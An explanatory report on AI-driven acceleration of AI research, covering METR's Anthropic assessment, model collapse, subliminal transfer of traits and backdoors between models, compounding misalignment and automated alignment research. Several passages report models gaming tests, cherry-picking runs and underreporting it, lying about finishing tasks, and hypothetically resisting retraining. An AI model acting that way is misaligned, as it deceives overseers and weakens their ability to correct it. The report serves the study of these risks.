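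Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also notes that these models are inconsistent with Anthropic having made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then continued at its old pace, which someone could argue from the public models alone.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has exactly doubled, AI alone would, by that estimate, have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. One researcher told METR that ideas used to take a day or two to implement, so people skipped experiments that they now run. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff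 did not agree on the cause, which suggests that the company's own data don't clearly show it either.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated reason in the report is that the information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

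The redactions affect some findings more than others. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot examine the analysis behind that finding. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

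### From faster progress to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Cotra reasons that a model's capability depends on the product of training compute and software efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If each used to supply half of total growth, and total growth doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, software efficiency has to grow three times as fast as before. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. The calculation assumes that a benchmark index tracks the product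 of compute and software efficiency.

Because experiments need chips as well as researchers, Cotra assumes that

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.5 × (computing power for experiments)^0.5

If computing power for experiments follows its earlier trend, the whole speed-up has to come from labour, and the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The formula assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and can partly replace each other.

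Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring and new chips made up for this at the old pace. At a faster pace, researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner, so the speed-up from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, labour must now be about ten times as fast, though she says the true number could be substantially higher or lower. It depends on how steeply ideas get harder to find (the growth model's β, which is poorly measured) and on how long AI has been driving the acceleration.

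Cotra uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean that research moves as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day that passes outside, with thinking, reading and meetings all ten times faster. This is a stronger effect than giving each researcher nine extra colleagues.

The result depends heavily on METR's starting estimate. The table shows the first two steps applied to different estimates, assuming that software previously supplied half of all progress and that faster research labour explains the entire acceleration. The last column drops the assumption that computing power for experiments continued its earlier trend.

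| Overall progress, relative to the old pace | Software progress | Research labour, if experiments get no extra computing power | Research labour, if computing power for experiments rises by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 | 4.8 |

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a reason to take the last column seriously. Researchers who produce ideas faster need more chips to test them, so a company whose researchers had sped up would have a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is separate from that used for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if computing power for experiments did grow faster, AI's share of the acceleration would be below 50%.

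The argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did. One could also credit AI with the extra chips, since its usefulness would be the reason for buying them. Even then, if the acceleration needs a growing supply of chips, limiting computing power for research would slow it, and Tadepalli concludes that the finding favours such limits.

Cotra notes that her estimate of ten fits what Anthropic's employees report. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In an earlier METR trial, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI and worse tools, but the trial shows how far off such impressions can be.

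### What Anthropic's own figures measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

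In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work at four times their normal speed. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticised a staff survey in that report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

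Part of the difficulty is that AI can speed up work by more than it increases the work's value. METR (2026), which surveyed AI users, explained that people with AI take on extra tasks that it does quickly but that would not have been worth doing otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic lists them among work that would not have happened without AI, so they did not save anyone four years.

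Another METR researcher, Kwa (2026), tried to estimate how much the eightfold rise in code speeds up research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, as Kwa assumes, their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This number hardly changes with how well code can substitute for other research work. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so an eightfold rise in code output means that AI made coding more than 20 times faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code substitutes well for other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, and the same eightfold rise requires coding to be only about four times faster. Both cases imply that total research output is roughly 2.8 to 3 times as high.

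The estimate depends more on how valuable the code is. Developers in METR's earlier trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Researchers may also write barely useful programs because doing so has become easy, or because they enjoy it. Kwa settles on a speed-up of about 2.5 times and notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

Cotra's first two steps, run in reverse from these figures, give a rough check on METR's estimate. Code output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By Kwa's formula, research labour was 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8 times as fast in those three periods. If software supplies half of all progress, the overall pace would have been about 1.1, 1.3 and 1.3 times the old pace.

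That is well short of a doubling but close to METR's estimate of 1.4 with all developers' models and the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for 2026. The gap could mean that AI now helps a lot with work other than coding, that the models available after June were much more useful, or that something besides AI caused much of the acceleration. The public evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

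Anthropic's tests of individual research skills show large gains where the goal is clear. Each new model gets the same task of making a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, for about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

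The evidence on judgement is thinner. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor choice and asked models to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Five months earlier, the best model had scored 51%. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the rise is more informative than either score alone.

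### Why other evidence points to a smaller effect

In October 2026, Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. This conflicts with METR's finding more directly than most sceptical evidence does, because both findings concern the pace of a whole company's progress.

The two companies may really differ, or the choice of tests and statistical assumptions may explain much of the disagreement, since some of METR's analyses gave 1.1, which would be hard to tell from a steady trend.

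A steady trend is also consistent with AI contributing a lot. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without extra help, and AI may be providing that help.

Epoch AI tested whether a model can invent a useful training method without human help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, gave each 3,000 hours of processor time, and asked them to beat a strong existing method.

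OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous measure, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch corrected for the slowdown and excluded improvements from repeated runs, and Sol seems to have achieved that 15% by copying known techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned it only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up didn't mention it at all.

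The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up. Neither matched the original, so implementing a known idea was also difficult for them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded and the result excludes the many human attempts that led nowhere. The test also covers only one research problem. Still, it shows that someone has to check every result when models exaggerate, and counts of code and experiments leave out that work.

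These findings are compatible with a doubling of progress at Anthropic, because Epoch measured what models can invent alone, while METR measured a company in which people choose the ideas and models do much of the work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers told METR about "signs of life".

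Other tests suggest that models do worst where nobody can easily check the answer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks make full automation look closer than it is because they consist mostly of narrow tasks with verifiable results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

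Some of the wider acceleration may also have a cause other than AI's contribution to research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new type of model can speed up progress across the industry even if AI did little of the research behind it.

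Sceptics also question why companies publish these numbers. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's June figures were unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public. Investors may like evidence that a company's technology improves itself. But Anthropic also has a reason to report low figures, because it has tied safety commitments to a doubling of progress. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. These opposing incentives make it hard to correct for bias, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the evidence.

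### Why a doubled pace does not reveal the gain

None of these findings shows that the gain of the research loop, meaning how much each improvement adds to the next, exceeds 1. A doubled pace measures only the size of AI's effect at one time. A single measurement of about 2 could come from the simple loop with a gain of 0.5, which stays at that level, or from the one with a gain of 1.2, which passes it in the second round.

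It takes several measurements over time to tell whether the loop is fading or has a gain above 1. If models keep improving but the pace stays at twice the old rate, the loop is probably fading. If the pace goes from double to triple to fivefold without a matching rise in staff or chips, the gain is probably above 1. METR compared one period with an earlier one, which shows that progress sped up but is much weaker evidence about whether it is still speeding up.

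The staff polls may not fill this gap, because they measured different things. The March figure of 4 is the median of a survey about output, and the October figure of 12 is an average of emoji votes about speed, so the difference may come from the questions. If productivity did triple in those seven months, it would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining loop, a 15% rise per point on the capability index, as long as the models gained fewer than about eight points.

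Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. Both extrapolations start from real trends, but whether those trends will continue is disputed. If Tadepalli is right about computing power for experiments, part of the acceleration comes from new chips, and the software loop has a lower gain than METR's headline figure suggests.

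Repeating METR's assessment every few months would help, especially if it also tracked computing power for experiments. Epoch AI has drafted a list that could accompany it, which rates over sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 for how far current models automate them. But existing measures are becoming less useful. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete tests no longer captured further increases in ability (Benzinga, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that public models' research skills are growing quickly while becoming harder to measure.

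## Whether flaws grow as models build their successors

A model that helps write the training data, code and tests for its successor can pass on its flaws as well as its improvements, and the successor then helps build the next model. Whether such flaws grow, persist or fade is mostly an open question, but researchers have exact results for one simple case, in which each model learns from data that earlier models produced.

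### Training on the output of earlier models

In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on samples from the one before. They tested several kinds of model, from simple statistical models to language models, and the models got worse with each generation. Researchers call this model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) surveys the subject and describes two stages. Models first lose rare cases, and later they produce a narrow range of output that no longer reflects the variety of the original data.

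Chance alone can make models lose rare cases. Suppose a certain proverb makes up one in 10,000 phrases in human writing, and a model reproduces that frequency exactly. A sample of 10,000 phrases from the model has a 37% chance of missing the proverb. If the next model copies the frequencies in a sample without the proverb, it will never use the proverb, and neither will later models trained the same way.

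Developers don't have to throw away their old data, though. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out how much difference keeping it makes in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The first model learns from T real data points. It then generates T new ones with fresh noise, the next model learns from those, and so on. Let E be the first model's expected squared error, which is σ²d/(T − d − 1) if the noise has variance σ² and there are d input variables. If each generation's data replace the previous data, the error after n generations is

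E · n

If all the data accumulate, including the original data, the error is

E · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < E · π²/6

After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first model's if each new batch of data replaces the old data, but only about 1.55 times if the batches accumulate. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64 times, because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. The tenth batch is a tenth of the total, so its noise moves the fitted line a tenth as far as it would if that batch were the only data. Since the error is squared, the batch adds only a hundredth as much error.

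Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered developers who discard the old data but generate enough new data each time that the dataset grows as fast as it would if they kept the old data. The error then grows slowly but without limit, so the original data help by more than just making the dataset larger.

| Generations | Error if new data replace old | Error if new data replace old but grow in volume | Error if all data accumulate |
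|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

Replacement corresponds to a gain of exactly 1 in the simple loop from the first section, because every old error carries over in full and each round adds a new one of the same size. Accumulation also keeps the old errors and only makes each new one smaller.

Small language models behaved as the mathematics predicts. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories and then on stories that the models wrote themselves. Each generation got worse at predicting real test stories when the new stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed as good or improved when they were added to it. In models that generate pictures of faces, error rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

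Later work has qualified this encouraging result. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from benefiting from further data. This doesn't contradict the accumulation bound, because an error can stay below a limit without falling as the dataset grows. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulating too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites earlier studies which found that adding fresh real data in every generation also prevents collapse.

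Developers can also check synthetic data before using it, such as by keeping only programs that run correctly. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which the checked portion of a synthetic dataset worked much better than unchecked data, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset. But a check that selects data by quality scores, such as the model's own confidence, often speeds up the loss of variety, according to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026).

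Even a good check doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that checking redirects the collapse, so that over many generations the models drift towards whatever the checker accepts. The paper puts an upper limit of C·√(2ε) on the resulting loss of reward, where C is the bound on the reward and ε measures how far the checker's judgements are from the truth. With C = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.2. Halving it requires cutting ε to a quarter of that value, 0.005.

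A biased checker is also a problem for the accumulation bound, which assumes that each generation's errors are random and independent. If every generation instead makes the same error, the formula that Gerstgrasser and colleagues derive for the fitted line gives a deviation proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. After ten generations, the squared error is about 8.6 times the first model's, compared with 1.55 times when errors are independent. Misalignment may well resemble the case where errors are shared. For example, if the model that grades answers gives flattering ones higher scores, it pushes every generation towards flattery.

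### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers could try to stop misalignment from spreading by removing bad examples from the training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this may not be enough, because a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, an effect they named subliminal learning.

In the procedure that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They delete every answer that contains anything other than numbers and train a copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. Although these lists contain only numbers, the student then often names the teacher's favourite animal as its own. In one of the paper's experiments, the share of answers that mentioned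 wolves rose from 9% to 50%.

This probably happens because teacher and student start from the same weights. Training that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also shifts its other behaviour towards the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues proved a limited version of this. If both models start from the same weights and the training step is small enough, imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective.

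A fondness for wolves is harmless, so later studies tested more worrying traits. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) used a chess game that a model can win only by cheating, such as by overwriting the position on the board. The teacher model tried to cheat in every game. Students trained only on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without this tendency.

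Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, again trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none with a man's name. A backdoor is harder to find than a general tendency, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never use it.

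Filtering training data has done little to stop these transfers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes students that became misaligned even though another model had removed misaligned answers from their training data. In one training method, the filter discarded 15 to 20% of the samples, and the students became as misaligned as those trained without it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model that favored a particular animal paraphrased ordinary text. Students trained on the paraphrases chose that animal up to 19 percentage points more often, even when the text expressed dislike of it.

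However, the effect often fails to appear:

- Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer when teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Later work suggests that ordinary language can carry a trait between different models where numbers can't.
- Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all of the student's weights. It occurred only with LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, and only if the addition was neither too small nor too large.
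- The student usually shows the trait only under the standing instructions, or system prompt, that it received in training. Without them, the 50% for wolves fell to 13%.
- Complex skills are hard to transfer. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the output of a random neural network. Its student learned part of this skill from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 likeliest next words, but learned nothing useful about the network from the teacher's text alone.

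A company that trains each successor from new starting weights would therefore avoid most of the known cases. Companies that make several models from one base, or repeatedly refine the same model with its own output, are more exposed. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the student models had weaker versions of their teachers' traits, which suggests that a trait would fade over several generations.

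Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested this over ten generations. They trained a model to prefer owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists. They then trained each new copy on the previous copy's lists. The owl-trained model mentioned owls in every answer about animals, its student in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

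From the first student to the tenth generation, each model kept on average about 90% of its predecessor's rate, a gain of 0.9, so the trait was fading. But the losses shrank over time, and Vo and colleagues can't tell whether the trait would eventually vanish or settle above zero. New flaws can also accumulate when the gain is just below 1. In the simple loop, if every generation adds a new flaw of the same size and keeps 90% of the old ones, the total settles at ten times what one generation adds.

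Vo and colleagues selected two of their three chains because the first models produced many usable number lists, so the 90% figure may be too high for a typical chain. Roe and colleagues, whose study they cite, followed seven traits over repeated rounds of training. The traits mostly faded or held steady, and in the few runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. This is some evidence against runaway traits, and the decline in writing quality suggests that developers might notice a trait that did grow.

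A trait can remain in a model even when a test doesn't detect it. When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions, the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction that the owl training had produced. When the researchers added the tenth-generation models' shift to the original model, it mentioned owls in 19% of its answers without any standing instructions.

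### The argument that misalignment compounds

Anthropic warned in June 2026 that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more common and harder to understand until people can no longer control the models. It presented this as one possibility among several and did not spell out the steps. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, supplies some of them, although he doesn't set them out as a single argument. The complete argument needs four premises:

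1. Current models have flaws that their developers have not found or cannot fix.
2. A flawed model affects its successor enough to pass on its flaws or cause new ones.
3. People and models don't correct flaws as fast as they arise.
4. Sooner or later, a flawed model will be able to prevent its own correction.

There is good evidence that current models have such flaws. Conitzer points to several safety failures of the past two years that he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated, including models that reason their way out of their safety training. Developers also know of flaws they haven't fixed. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lies about having finished in 29% of samples.

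It is less clear how strongly a model's flaws affect its successor. The experiments with hidden traits show that a successor can inherit them, but the traits usually weakened. Those experiments also tested only one way a model can pass on flaws. A model that helps build its successor can also cause flaws by grading answers badly, choosing the wrong experiments or writing a test that misses a problem. These flaws need not resemble the model's own, and the hidden-trait results give no reason to expect them to be smaller.

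One popular plan is to have AI do the research that keeps AI aligned with human intentions. Conitzer argues that if people hand over this research completely, building the system that takes it over is the last alignment work they do, so everything afterwards depends on whether they get that system right. He doubts that people could keep giving useful feedback, because the process might be too fast or the decisions too complex. He compares this to asking your dog whether you should move to Japan or Turkey, when the dog can't understand the options well enough to help.

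This argument is strongest against complete automation. People who still do some of the work, or who can stop the process and inspect it, may be able to correct later mistakes. Conitzer concedes that some automated alignment research would be better than none if companies pursue recursive self-improvement anyway, though he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

Efforts to correct flaws could also fall behind because AI helps more with research on capabilities. Lermen (2026) explains in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that capability research has clear measures of success, such as whether a program passes its tests, and developers can reward a model for meeting them. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to score, especially since models can often tell when someone is testing them. If automation speeds up capability research more than alignment research, each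 new model will be more powerful but not correspondingly better understood.

Lermen also defends the premise that a flawed model could prevent its own correction. Today, developers expect that they can go back to an earlier model, retrain the current one or pause. A misaligned system far more capable than people might mislead them about its intentions, resist retraining and prevent its own replacement. Whether it could do so depends more on its capability than on the size of the flaw, so flaws could become far more dangerous from one generation to the next even if they stayed equally common or became somewhat rarer.

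How much flaws accumulate depends heavily on how often they are corrected. Suppose a sound model has a 5% chance of producing a flawed successor. If flawed models never produce sound ones, a line of models that starts sound has a 64% chance of being flawed after 20 generations. If a flawed model has a 50% chance of producing a sound successor, the chance of being flawed levels off at about 9%. These numbers are invented, and a fixed 5% is a strong assumption, but most of the disagreement about compounding is about how likely repair is and whether it would become less likely as models become more capable.

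### Whether each generation can correct the next

Anthropic also described the opposite outcome, in which models are aligned and capable enough to find safety methods that people have missed, or wise enough to stop development if they can't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work before criticising it. Developers start with a model, Agent 0, that is not scheming, meaning it doesn't secretly pursue goals of its own. Agent 0 and human researchers gather evidence on whether the next model, Agent 1, is scheming. If there is good enough evidence that it isn't, Agent 1 helps assess Agent 2, and so on. As long as each step in capability is small, the current model should be able to do the work needed for the next one.

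This plan is worth taking seriously because each generation brings better researchers and many more of them, so the chance of repairing flaws could rise over time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith analyses the plan and notes that much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating.

The best experimental evidence for the plan is the Anthropic experiment from the previous section, in which AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap and two people closed 23%. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the agents' task, which resembles supervising a more capable successor. A weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The agents had to get the strong model as close as possible to the performance it would reach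 with correct labels. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, closing 23% of the gap would bring the strong model to about 65%, and closing 97% would bring it to about 79%.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 hours, on methods for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. The two researchers they were compared with had spent a week tuning four existing methods, so the comparison is between a large search for new methods and a short effort to improve old ones. The result still shows that agents can do useful safety research when a score measures their progress.

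Not all of the methods worked in other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one closed 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on programming problems. The second-best closed 75% on mathematics but made the results on programming worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They tried only one method and suspect that they implemented it poorly, so this is weak evidence that such methods can't work on large models. It does show that a method's high score on a small model doesn't guarantee that a company can use it as a safety technique.

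The agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. The researchers disqualified the entries in which they detected cheating.

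They could do so partly because they had the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that nobody has an answer key for whether a new, more capable model is secretly misaligned. Giving such a model the chance to cause serious harm would be too dangerous a test, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what that evidence means. Anthropic agrees that it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation". It hopes that better methods for learning from weak supervision could eventually train agents for less clear-cut tasks, but someone would still need to know whether the training had worked on those tasks.

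Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated safety research could go badly wrong even if no agent is scheming. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice and keep making the ones that people miss. They may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. An agent might, for example, name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. The case closest to a self-reinforcing loop of errors arises if agents invent their own measures of alignment, because a flaw in one measure affects all the later research that relies on it.

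Several correct results can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies find no scheming in a new model, and each had a 30% chance of missing it if it was there. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss scheming is about six in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, the assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and every study would miss scheming if it were false. The chance that all ten would miss it is then at least 5%, more than 8,000 times higher. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so their work is especially likely to share such assumptions. Wen and colleagues saw a mild form of this. Their agents soon converged on similar ideas unless each was given a different starting point.

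Science usually recovers from shared mistakes. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance, the ether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on such a recovery, because they might discover a mistake only by releasing a dangerous model.

For now, developers can often repair flaws. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Developers can release a model, discover a problem and fix it in the next one, with tolerable harm in the meantime. This approach fails if models become able to do irreparable harm before researchers can reliably assess them, because people can repair a flaw only if they are still in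 control when they discover it. In the calculation above, a 50% chance of repair reduces the long-run share of flawed models to 9%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 generations is flawed stays at 64%.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could measure how well flaws can be repaired. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would use other agents to help find them. Because the first team knows where the errors are, researchers could count how many were missed and see which kinds are hardest to catch. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether AI helps more with finding errors or with hiding them.

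## Detecting a dangerous acceleration in time

People can slow the research loop, or repair the flaws that models pass on, only if they notice a problem while they can still act. A warning has to come early, convince the people who receive it, and trigger a response they have already agreed on. The automatic trading halt in the flash crash met all three conditions. AI companies have many possible signals and a few written thresholds. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met one of its own thresholds, so we can examine how such a warning works in practice.

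### Candidate warning signals

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores may not reflect how far companies have automated their research, or what the consequences are. It recommends that companies also track how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, where computing power goes, and how many errors human reviewers miss. Because every metric has gaps, the paper advises reading several together. For example, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while people also find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either trend alone.

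| Signal | What it leaves out | How late it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trends | Work that is hard to grade, and the cause of any acceleration | After several new models, when the research behind them is over |
| Length of tasks completed | The choice of problems, and anything longer than the longest test task | Once testers get access to a model |
| Share of research led by AI | How much the AI-led work matters and how well people check it | Almost at once, but only inside the company |
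| Researcher output | The value of the output, and time spent waiting for chips | Almost at once, but only inside the company |
| Spending on experiments | Whether AI, investors or rivals caused the increase | Before the results of the experiments |

Benchmark trends are the easiest sign of acceleration for outsiders to follow, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that by the time a trend shows faster progress, the research that produced it has already happened. Measurement error adds to the delay. Suppose a capability index normally rises by one point a month and each model's score could be off by two points. If the pace doubles, the index gains one extra point a month, so it takes more than two months for the gap from the old trend to exceed the error. If the pace rises tenfold, this takes about a week, provided there is a new model to test. A very large acceleration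 is therefore easier to detect than a moderate one, and most of the delay in detecting it comes from training models, testing them and arguing about the results.

Even a clear jump in AI progress doesn't show what caused it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of progress in two months. Anthropic attributed all the gains it could identify to human research but would not share details, so nobody outside the company could check this.

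The length of tasks that models can complete is easier to interpret. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers, four of whom brought up this measure. One said that if the trend holds, "you can put it on a calendar", and guessed that models were about five doublings away from handling 40-hour tasks. The date depends heavily on the doubling time. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, Forecasting AI Futures estimates a doubling time of about 6.5 months over the longer run and 3 to 4 months since 2024. Five doublings would take nearly three years at the slower rate and about a year and a half at the faster one.

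Testers are also running out of long tasks. When METR tested Mythos Preview, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A model that completed four of those five could have a true success rate from about 28% to 99% on tasks that long.

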